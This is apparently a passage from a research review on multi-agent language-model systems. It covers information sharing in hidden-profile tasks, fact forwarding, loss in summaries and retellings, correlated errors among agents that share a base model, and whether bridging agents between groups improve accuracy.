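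Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, agents with the facts split among them were right 30.1 percent of the time on average after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with full information. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 67.1 percent after discussion and 98.1 percent with full information. Doing well alone did not reliably predict doing well in a group.

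People also find these tasks hard. On three of them, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for agents that had all the facts. Discussion closed about 54 percent of the gap for people and 31 percent for the agents.

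### What goes wrong in the discussion

The agents might have failed to share the facts or failed to combine them. To find out which, Li and colleagues made every agent reveal all its facts in the first round. They also tried a "secretary" agent that summarised each round, and a short protocol in which each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason the leading option might be wrong, then weighed the evidence and voted. The table shows accuracy on 18 of the tasks.

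| Change to the discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Short protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals everything | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the agents had shared the facts, both models nearly always combined them correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider what others might know but have not yet said, and agree too early on the option favoured by the facts they all have from the start. Agents in weaker groups wrote messages like "I agree—let's choose East Town" before anyone had mentioned the fire.

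On the three tasks that people also did, instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy from 23.3 to 46.7 percent, still well below the 73.3 percent they reached with full information. Accuracy fell from 23.3 percent after 15 rounds of discussion to 13.3 percent after 20. The gain from discussion shrank from 35 percentage points in groups of three to less than one point in groups of seven, though most group sizes had only five to seven tasks.

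Making one of four GPT-4.1 agents argue against the others doubled their accuracy to 49.2 percent, but the same change cut the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash agents from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. A designer therefore can't assume that a contrarian bridging agent will bring out more facts.

Software can also decide who speaks. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that asks for evidence from the agent that has said least, because that agent is most likely to have unshared information. To challenge the leading answer, the controller calls on the agent that disagrees most with the group. In tests with 12 models on tasks like those in HiddenBench, this improved accuracy over fixed speaking orders and sometimes over giving every agent all the facts. The controller tries out several possible messages before adding one to the discussion, so its total compute includes the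 discarded ones.

### Forwarding facts instead of debating them

A more direct solution is to have agents forward the facts themselves. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two approaches on HiddenBench, using groups of four agents running the newer model Qwen3.8-27B. With fact forwarding, an agent may pass on only the facts it was given. A tool copies them word for word, and the software rejects any line that is not one of the task's facts.

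To make token use comparable, He and colleagues convert the tokens that a group writes into the number of independent agents that would write the same total.

| How the four agents exchange information | Accuracy | Cost in independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | 36.9% | 8.6 |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| Debate, three rounds, with a hint that facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 |
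| All facts attached to a shared record, with comments | 88.1% | 7.9 |
| Fact forwarding | 95.9% | 6.2 |

Fact forwarding was 27 percentage points more accurate than two rounds of debate and used fewer tokens. It was also slightly more accurate than a single agent with all the facts and the same budget, which reached 94.2 percent.

A tougher comparison is with how often at least one of the independent agents would be right, since no vote or judge choosing among their answers could do better. With the same budget as fact forwarding, that limit is about 65 percent, so fact forwarding's accuracy beyond it must come from the exchange. Two rounds of debate did no better than the limit for their own budget. When every agent already had the whole question, debate and two other established methods did not even beat a majority vote with the same budget, because the messages mostly repeated what the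 receiving agents already knew.

HiddenBench makes forwarding easier than it would be in most deployments. Each private fact is a separate sentence that the software can identify as a fact. A5, by contrast, would have to find the date in an e-mail, among other details that may or may not matter to group B. The HiddenBench agents also all shared one message board, so no fact had to pass through a chain of groups. The results support copying source text across a bridge, but they don't show how well an agent can pick out the right text.

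### Storing: notes about notes

A5 may have to keep the date for a while, since the order of talks determines when it next reaches B1. If its context fills up before then, the software may replace older messages with a summary. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) used 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules to measure what such summaries lose. In one world, an agent has to work out that two lamps display the right settings for two dials.

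One agent played eight games in the same world and kept its whole history. This was compared with a chain of eight agents that played one game each, with every agent leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight games, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent gained from its history.

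Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writer could consult the records of all earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. With one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the notes stated 47 percent of a world's rules, up from 24 percent. Instructions to record evidence or revise the old note carefully made little difference. Neither the length limit nor the change of agent was the main problem. The designers had fitted each world's complete rules into 300 characters, and a chain of agents that passed on the full record did as well as the single agent.

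These agents had to discover rules over several games, which is harder than remembering a date. But the same problem can affect a fact whose importance becomes clear only later. If A5 leaves the Thursday date out of its summary because nobody has asked about it, A5 cannot recover the date from that summary. A5 should therefore keep the supplier's e-mail in a file and write any new summary from the e-mail.

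### Retelling: one short path or several long ones

Suppose a fact survives each retelling with probability *p*. The path from A1 to B4 over the bridge takes three retellings: A1 tells A5, A5 tells B1, and B1 tells B4. The fact therefore arrives with probability *p*³. Now suppose that A1 and B4 are instead connected by *m* separate detours through other groups, each six retellings long. The probability that the fact arrives by at least one of them is

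1 − (1 − *p*⁶)^*m*

If *p* is 0.9, the short path delivers the fact 73 percent of the time, two detours 78 percent and three detours 90 percent. Two detours deliver it more often than the short path if *p* is above about 0.85, and three do if *p* is above about 0.73. If the agents are less reliable than that, the short path is better.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) gives realistic values for *p*. Zeng wrote short work briefs containing twelve invented facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, and sent them through chains of six agents. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had instructions to pass on all of it. With a strong model, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived all six retellings in each of five message formats. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, between 61 and 82 percent did. The average *p* per retelling was therefore at least 0.995 for the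 strong model and 0.92 to 0.97 for the small one.

| *p* | One path of three retellings | Two paths of six | Three paths of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 51% | 46% | 60% |
| 0.92 | 78% | 85% | 94% |
| 0.97 | 91% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 0.995 | 98.5% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Strong models that only repeat what they receive hardly need a second path. But Zeng's agents didn't have to choose which facts to pass on. If agents mention a fact only half the time, *p* can be no higher than 0.5, and a single short path delivers the fact more than twice as often as three long ones. The formula also assumes that the detours fail independently, but agents on the same base model may all leave out the same fact. If several paths run through A5, an omission by A5 blocks all of them.

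The average *p* doesn't show when the losses occur. When the weak model had to put the brief into JSON, a data format with fixed labels, it lost 20 percent of the facts in the first retelling but only another 5 percentage points in the next five. When told to write prose and keep every fact, name and number exact, it lost about 4 percent in the first retelling and another 14.5 points after that. The strong model did well in every format. Given the same instruction, it kept every fact in prose and used about a quarter fewer tokens than in JSON.

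Earlier work was more pessimistic. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that errors build up when models repeatedly process their own output, mainly in chains of translations. Less random word choice and stricter prompts reduced the errors. Zeng argues that losses are severe only when the model is weak or the task changes the content, as translation does. This is another reason for a bridging agent to forward the original e-mail.

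### Believing: accurate copies and persuasive ones

A faithful chain also preserves mistakes. In some of his weak-model chains, Zeng replaced one person's name with a false one after the third retelling. Three retellings later, the false name remained in 83 to 100 percent of these chains, depending on the format. The agents had no way to detect the error, since nothing else in the message contradicted the name.

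A convincing style does not show that a message is accurate. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports that people found content more polished and credible after it had passed through a chain of models, although its facts had degraded and it offered fewer perspectives. Agents may not react the same way, but He and colleagues describe a related problem. In one of their groups, an agent that already had every fact chose the wrong answer after reading another agent's argument. When the agents forwarded only facts, all four chose correctly.

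An explanation can still be more useful than a bare answer. Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, tested networks of 100 agents running Llama 3.1 8B. They gave 35 percent of the agents a text with the correct answer to a question and the rest a text that could be correct, wrong, incomplete or empty. After ten rounds, between 46 and 59 percent of agents gave the true answer when they could exchange only answers, and between 54 and 70 percent did when they could write 100 tokens. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the results with bare answers had standard deviations of about 41 percentage points.

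### Where capable agents and good data sit

Jain and colleagues also varied which agents got the correct text. More agents ended up with the truth when the text went to influential agents, those at the start of a chain, near the root of a tree or with many links in a less regular network. Giving it to less influential agents changed little. When a network mixed models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, it did better if the larger model ran the agents with the most links.

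Liu and colleagues found the same for coordination. Each agent had to choose a colour different from its neighbours', and some agents ran on a stronger model than others. Placing the stronger agents at the centre instead of the edge reduced the number of conflicts by 1.5 in networks of 8 agents and by 10.6 in networks of 50.

Neither result is specifically about bridges. In their irregular networks, Jain and colleagues judged agents' influence by how many links they had, not by whether they connected groups. They leave the question of how best to distribute data from the perspective of the "Strength of Weak Ties" to future work. Their experiments therefore don't show whether giving the supplier's e-mail to A5 would help more than giving it to an agent inside group A with as many links.

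### Hubs that agents build themselves

In those experiments, the researchers set each agent's position in the network, but He et al. let the agents decide. Four identical agents running Qwen3.8-27B worked on HiddenBench. Each had the right to read only one message from another agent, but could give that right away. In 34.5 percent of runs, one agent collected enough reading rights to see every fact and became a hub. Across all runs, allowing transfers raised accuracy from 49.6 to 67.7 percent. With a planning round beforehand, accuracy reached 82.2 percent.

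When the researchers capped how much any agent could read, so that no single hub could form, the agents built relays instead. Most were two-level trees, in which one agent passed a second agent's facts to a third. The relaying agent is in A5's position, although nobody assigned it the role. Accuracy was 68.9 percent, compared with 57.1 percent when agents could forward only their own facts.

Without the cap, a self-organising group used as many tokens as 21 independent agents. Self-organising groups used about two thirds of their tokens on coordination, mostly on negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub. A hub that the researchers appointed in advance reached 86.3 percent using about as many tokens as 11 agents.

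The behaviour was also largely specific to one model. Three other Qwen models and GLM-4.5-Air never formed a hub in the same test, and gpt-oss-120b formed one in 4.5 percent of runs. None of the five gained more than 4 percentage points from being allowed to transfer reading rights.

Given only the rules, the 27B model could also write a prompt in advance that told its group to set up a hub. On a slightly smaller set of tasks, groups following this prompt reached 87.9 percent and used about as much compute as nine agents, less than half of what self-organising groups used. The self-organising groups had used most of their compute to agree on who should collect the facts, which a developer can specify in a few sentences.

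## How often agents with the same base model make the same errors

If A5 forwards the supplier's e-mail across the bridge, B1 may notice something that A5 got wrong. This second reading is less useful if the two agents misread the same e-mails, as they often will when they run on the same base model. On questions that call for a rough estimate, thirty copies of a model can be barely more accurate than one.

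### What error correlation measures

Suppose A5 and B1 each misread 10 percent of all e-mails. If their errors are independent, both misread the same e-mail 1 percent of the time. If they always misread the same ones, it is 10 percent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

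Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *r* is the error correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If *r* is 0.3, both agents misread 3.7 percent of the e-mails, and if *r* is 0.9, they both misread 9.1 percent. So when A5 is wrong, B1 is right 63 percent of the time if *r* is 0.3, but only 9 percent of the time if *r* is 0.9.

For numerical answers, such as sales forecasts, *r* is the ordinary correlation between the two agents' errors over many questions. It is high if both agents overestimate some answers and both underestimate others.

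Equal accuracy doesn't imply correlated errors. In the example, both agents misread 10 percent of the e-mails whatever the value of *r*.

Agreement is also a poor measure of shared errors, because accurate agents agree on correct answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

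Agents that talk to each other can end up with the same errors even if they started with different ones. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that agents' successes and failures often coincided more when the agents answered in a chain or debated than when they answered separately. To measure how often agents make the same errors because they share a base model, researchers need the answers the agents gave before exchanging any messages.

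Agents can make correlated errors even when each draws its answer independently. Suppose a model gets 20 percent of questions wrong. If its chance of error is 20 percent on every question, two copies' errors have a correlation of 0, and a vote among many copies will nearly always be right. If it always fails on the same fifth of the questions, the correlation is 1 and a vote doesn't improve accuracy. The correlation therefore depends on the questions as well as the model.

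### The effective number of independent agents

Suppose *n* agents estimate the same quantities. Their errors average out to zero over many questions and have variance σ², and every pair of agents has correlation *r*. The variance of the group's average combines *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ² (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent agents would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent agents:

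*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7 independent agents, and at a correlation of 0.9 they count as 10/9.1, or about 1.1. As more agents are added, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so it can't exceed about 3.3 at a correlation of 0.3, or 1.1 at 0.9. Liu and colleagues' averaging model gave the ten-agent network an effective sample size of 9.9 only because they assumed independent errors.

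The formula leaves out any error that is the same on every question. If all ten agents forecast sales 15 percent too high every month, their average is also 15 percent too high.

Votes have a similar limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model each agent's error as the result of a hidden score, part of which is common to all agents. If each agent alone is wrong with probability ε, and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an ever larger group approaches

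Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Agents that are wrong 20 percent of the time alone can get down to about 6 percent at a ρ of 0.3, but only to about 19 percent at 0.9.

### Thirty copies of one model

The most direct measurement uses Fermi questions, which ask for quantities one can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to 529 of these questions from 15 models, before the agents had exchanged any messages. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

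They split each error into three parts:

error = μ + *c*ⱼ + *u*ⱼₖ

The first part, μ, is the model's average error over all questions. The second, *c*ⱼ, is how far the model's usual error on question *j* differs from that average. The third, *u*ⱼₖ, is how far the error in one answer differs from the model's usual error on that question. Averaging many answers to the same question shrinks only the third part. If a model's answers to a question range from five to twenty times too high, the average of thirty answers will still be roughly ten times too high.

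The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty agents were therefore equivalent to 1.10 independent ones, and averaging their answers reduced a single agent's error by a median of only 1.7 percent. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. Errors in answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, which would make thirty agents equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

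The agents made the same errors because they shared a model that was wrong about the answer, not because they influenced each other. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's mean error on a question in a given run, the remaining errors of two teammates were practically uncorrelated.

Letting the agents exchange answers didn't help much. Teams of five first answered separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own in two further rounds. The spread of answers within teams fell by 93 percent, but the error shared by all of a model's answers changed by less than 1 percent. Agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much.

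These were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning. The models got 30 to 63 percent of answers wrong by a factor of more than 100. The figure of 0.906 may not hold for the strongest current models or for easier tasks, such as reading a date in an e-mail.

### Different models, similar errors

Kim and colleagues' earlier study covered many more models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

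Shared errors affect models that check other models' work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, that model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. It counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found even more overlap among 15 newer models. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The 87 percent figure may overstate the overlap, depending on how the researchers counted questions that only one model missed.

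A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. The vote did worse partly because weak models counted as much as strong ones. But the average model was right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 15 models that accurate would be right about 98 percent of the time if their errors were independent. At least one model gave the correct answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

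*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed on an answer, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

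"Wrong" here means that a model disagreed with the majority of 100 people. If models consistently understand a word like "some" differently from most people, that counts as a shared error, even if their reading is better. People's judgements were also correlated, but less than the models'. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people was equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, depending on the set of questions.

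Different models can make very similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.771 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Surprising events also raise the correlation, because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found lower correlations, between 0.38 and 0.65, among five models on everyday calculations.

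The table applies the effective-number formula to ten agents with each of these correlations.

| Who answers | Task | Error correlation | Ten count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Fermi questions | 0.906 | 1.1 |
| Different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Fermi questions | 0.591 | 1.6 |
| Different models (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | Forecasts | 0.771 | 1.3 |
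| Different models (*The ORCA Benchmark*) | Everyday calculations | 0.38 to 0.65 | 2.3 to 1.5 |
| Different models (Kohli) | Comparing two sentences | 0.391 | 2.2 |
| People (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | Forecasts | 0.1 to 0.3 | 5.3 to 2.7 |

Only the first row is about agents with the same base model. The other rows are for comparison and show how much overlap remains when a developer uses different models.

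### Why the errors overlap

Copies of one model share everything the model learned, including its mistakes. When different models make the same errors, the likely causes are similar training data, similar fine-tuning (the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant) and questions with an attractive wrong answer.

Models with a common origin make more similar errors. On the larger leaderboard, pairs of models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and pairs from the same company did so about 7 points more often. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. He attributes the difference to shared training data, architecture and training methods.

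But errors are almost as correlated between model families as within them. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. If that trend continues, choosing two strong models from competing companies will provide less independence over time.

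The effect of fine-tuning is harder to isolate because developers rarely publish the details. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's output varied less than its training data, especially if the model was fine-tuned on human feedback. That work concerns variety within one model, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning adds to the overlap between models.

Every model tends to make certain errors for reasons that have little to do with its origin. In the Colombian test, models tended to choose a concrete, plausible option when the right answer was "both" or "none of the above". Some questions depended on a document the models did not have, or on a court ruling issued after their training. All ten agents would get such questions wrong because none of them had the necessary information, and a more diverse group might too.

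Fortuna and Bertalanič found that every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones in its Fermi answers. Some of a model's error is common to all its answers to a question but varies between questions, and this pattern explained only about 17 percent of that error. Mistakes in the answer key also explained little. They conclude that they cannot identify the cause from their data.

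### Personas, prompts and sampling

Developers often give copies of one model different roles in the hope that the copies will reason differently. Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, had a model invent and play a panel of five medical specialists for each case. They report that the personas made the agents' errors measurably less correlated, but acknowledge that errors from the shared base model remain a problem.

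Even so, the panels found 4 to 12 percentage points more of the correct diagnoses than a single agent did, except with the smallest model, where the panel did worse. The specialists pooled their suggestions in one list before discussing them. Unlike averaging, this allowed a correct diagnosis to be considered even if only one specialist thought of it.

Giving agents different personas makes their errors differ more on some tasks than on others. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the same model took six tests as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The correlation between the sceptic's errors and the advocate's ranged from 0.288 to 0.983 across the tests, while the correlation between the advocate's and the domain expert's ranged from 0.671 to 0.927. Telling a model to doubt seems to change its answers more than telling it to be an expert does.

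However, a low correlation can also mean that an agent is making more random errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore credited a change with reducing shared error only if the team also became more accurate.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of answers but changed the error of a team of ten by about 1 percent at most. In Kohli's panel, a higher temperature and reworded prompts left the effective number at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

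Giving each agent a different method for breaking down the Fermi problem did better, cutting the error of a team of five models by 4.6 percent, though the result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested. A different method can change the answer a model tends towards, whereas a higher temperature mostly scatters answers around it.

### When like-minded agents drift

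A shared leaning can also appear during a conversation between agents that start out in agreement. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) gave two agents running on one model the same strong political opinion and had them exchange 20 messages. Neither agent received an opposing argument, so neither had a reason to change its position. The researchers ran 50 such conversations for nearly every combination of nine models, eight topics and two political sides, and another model judged the stance of each message.

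All nine models drifted, mostly from conservative positions towards liberal ones. The researchers tested larger groups with one model, Mixtral, on climate change. Agents that started as conservatives moved to the liberal side in 92 percent of conversations between two agents, 96 percent with five and 86 percent with ten. Adding agents did not dilute the leaning, since each new agent had the same leaning.

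Questioning the agents one at a time would not have revealed most of this. When Coppolillo and colleagues gave the same agents a questionnaire, most models answered in line with their assigned opinion. A developer who tests each agent alone before deployment could therefore conclude that the agents have no leaning.

The set-up probably exaggerated the drift. Whenever the judging model detected a new stance, the software rewrote the agent's instructions to match, so a single stray message could have a lasting effect. The judging model's verdicts are also uncertain. It found no drift in Mixtral's conversations between liberal agents about climate change, while a second judging model found drift in 30 percent of them. The nine models are also old now, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 among the newest.

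An agent that drifts towards its model's leaning is not always making an error. Most of the topics were political questions without a correct answer. On climate change, the agents that abandoned their assigned opinion moved towards the scientific consensus that human activity is the main cause. The experiment shows that conversation can bring out a leaning that all the agents share, as in Yazici and colleagues' networks, where agents turned against bitcoin. Whether this makes the group more accurate depends on whether the leaning is correct.

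### Where errors overlap less

The correlation depends on the task. When 14 of the 15 models estimated how many objects were in a container instead of answering Fermi questions, the correlation fell to 0.733 between two answers from the same model and to 0.368 between answers from different models. Averaging thirty answers from one model, gpt-oss-20b, cut its error by 21.7 percent. The figures are imprecise because there were only 15 container questions, but they fit the theory that averaging helps when answers to the same question vary a lot.

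*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* also found much stronger correlations on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, than on school mathematics and two collections of harder problems. Perhaps a model that has learned a false fact repeats it every time, while a mistake in a long calculation may happen in one run and not the next. If so, a second copy of a model is more useful for checking arithmetic than remembered facts.

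Choosing models for their diversity can also help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured the similarity of two models' answers by how much smaller the answers became when compressed together instead of separately. Answers that share phrasing and structure shrink more when compressed together. After correcting for length and for the characters used, they found that pairs of models with less similar answers gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks.

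Tieman and Markou then picked the 200 most diverse groups of five models and compared them with groups of similar accuracy. The diverse groups reached a wrong majority on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for the others, and a correct majority on 72.4%, compared with 71.6%. They call the underlying association modest, partly because the 38 models were so similar. But the measure doesn't require an answer key, so a developer can use it before knowing which questions the agents will face.

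Mixing models also reduced error on the Fermi questions. A team of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 percent less error than the average for teams made up of copies of just one of the five. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. If one available model is clearly better than the rest, a developer may do best to run every agent on it and accept the correlated errors. A bridge can then still bring in new evidence, but its opinion will hardly be independent.

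## Whether a bridge still helps when both sides run the same model

When both sides run the same base model, a bridge can still pass on new evidence, but its judgements are less useful. Suppose A5 sends B1 an e-mail that nobody in group B has seen, along with its opinion that the date in the e-mail looks like a typing error. The e-mail is new evidence for group B, but the opinion adds very little because B1 would probably have reached the same one.

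### What pooling removes

Suppose all ten agents estimate how many pallets will arrive next month. Each agent's report is then

report*ᵢ* = truth + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *b* is the model's bias on this question, which every agent on that model shares, and *e*ᵢ is noise from agent *i*'s own context and from random word choice. The average of *n* reports is

truth + *b* + (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

As with the Fermi estimates, averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. If 30 pallets are coming and the model tends to guess 10 too many, group A might average 41 and group B 39. Pooling them gives 40, and the two groups' close agreement looks like evidence that 40 is correct.

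Taking the median doesn't remove the shared error either. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that the error remains under any rule where adding the same amount to every answer adds that amount to the result, which includes the mean, the median and the trimmed mean.

If each agent's error has a variance of 1, and errors have the measured correlation of 0.906 between copies of one model, then the bias has a variance of 0.906 across questions and the noise has the remaining 0.094. The average of group A's five estimates has an error variance of 0.906 + 0.094/5, or 0.925. Adding five more agents on the same model lowers it to 0.906 + 0.094/10, or 0.915.

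If group B runs a different model, the correlation between the groups is 0.591. The bias now has a part common to both models, with a variance of 0.591, and a part specific to each, with a variance of 0.315. Pooling halves the variance of the specific part, so the total variance is 0.591 + 0.315/2 + 0.094/10 = 0.758.

| Whose estimates go into the average | Error variance | Typical error compared with group A alone |
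|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 0.925 | – |
| Both groups, same model | 0.915 | 0.5% smaller |
| Both groups, different models | 0.758 | 9.5% smaller |
| Both groups, fully independent errors | 0.462 | 29% smaller |

Both correlations come from small models on one task. The agents had identical prompts and no documents, so the figures describe groups with no useful information about the question in their contexts. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test agents that could look up relevant facts. The calculation also leaves out any tendency to err in the same direction on most questions. In their main experiment, all 15 models overestimated on average, and averaging across models did not reduce the overestimate.

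### Four messages across the bridge

Suppose A1 has found the current supplier contract in an archive folder where nobody expected it. Group B has no opinion about where the file is, so a shared bias hardly matters, and B1 can check the location by opening the file. A shared model might even make the message more valuable, since copies of one model probably search the same places and overlook the same ones. In the hidden-profile tests by He and colleagues, all four agents ran on one model and still gained a great deal from forwarding facts.

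The opposite case is an estimate that both groups make from what the model learned in training. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had six copies of Qwen2.5-7B answer multiple-choice questions for 20 rounds. Each agent saw only which answers its partners had chosen. The software paired agents either with similar preferences or from different camps, as a bridge would. On 100 questions chosen because the model was very uncertain about them, 33.3 percent of final answers were correct with similar partners and 33.6 percent with bridging. On an easier test, the figures were 87.0 and 88.1 percent. Bridging produced more unanimous groups on the hard questions, but most of the additional groups agreed on a wrong answer.

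The third message is a document that both groups misread. A delivery note gives the date as "03/04", by which the supplier means 3 April, but the model reads it as 4 March. A5 rightly forwards the note itself, which avoids garbling it, but B1 misreads the date in the same way. Group B needs a second document, such as an order confirmation with the month spelled out, or a reader that interprets dates differently.

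*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured this kind of joint misreading with three copies of a model that each had to work out what a teammate was thinking. With Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independent errors would predict. But some teammates are hard for any model to read, and that difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. Running group B on a different model would remove only the part of the excess that is specific to the first model.

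The last message is true, but the model rates it as unlikely. Suppose the supplier confirms an order of 4,000 pallets instead of the usual 40 because the customer is filling a new warehouse. A5 might treat the number as a typing error and leave it out, and B1 might reject it for the same reason.

How much a message should change B1's estimate depends on whether it contains the supplier's confirmation or only A5's word. Suppose the model initially assigns such an order a 1 percent chance of being real. If B1 reads the confirmation and estimates that a supplier would state this figure by mistake once in a thousand confirmations, it should raise that chance to 91 percent. If it gets only A5's word and estimates that agents make such mistakes 5 percent of the time, it should raise the chance to only 17 percent.

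In experiments, models usually follow a document that contradicts their training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that nearly all of the five models it tested followed the document at least 95 percent of the time. They followed it less often when the fact was famous, and a Llama model did so only 72 percent of the time for the best-known facts. According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), earlier studies also found that models follow outside evidence more readily when their own belief is weak.

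A5 would probably not distort the figure much either. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes* (2026) had models write text from data that were either true or deliberately false, and the false data lowered the quality score by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect was three to four times larger when another model did the scoring, but still small. Bare claims do much worse, as Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment showed with its high thresholds for implausible claims.

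### The argument against bridges under a shared model

The case against such bridges can be put as a short argument:

1. A bridge helps a group learn the truth only if the other side has something the group lacks.
2. Agents on the same base model know the same things and make the same errors.
3. Two groups on the same model therefore have nothing to offer each other.
4. A bridge between them therefore doesn't help.

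The first premise is close to Granovetter's own reason for valuing bridges. The second is true of what the model learned in training, and roughly true of its errors on some tasks, but it ignores what agents have in their contexts. Ten otherwise identical agents that each watch a different inbox have information to share, though they might well have none if they had all read the same folder. The third step therefore fails whenever the groups' contexts differ in a relevant way.

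Someone who accepts this could still object that one model reads all the inboxes, so the agents will misread different e-mails in similar ways. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, give a formula for how much different documents help. If agents share a fraction *s* of their evidence, the correlation between their errors is

*r* = *s*²*V*₁ / (*s*²*V*₁ + (1 − *s*)²*V*₂)

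where *V*₁ is the variance of the error from shared evidence and *V*₂ that of the error from private evidence. If the two variances are equal, agents that share everything have a correlation of 1, and agents that share half have a correlation of 0.5.

The formula assumes that errors from private evidence are independent, which is exactly what the objection denies. If those errors have a correlation of *c*, and the variances are equal, the result is

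*r* = (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²*c*) / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

With half the evidence shared, *r* is 0.75 if *c* is 0.5, and 0.95 if *c* is 0.9. Different documents always reduce the correlation, but only slightly if the model has a strong bias in how it reads them.

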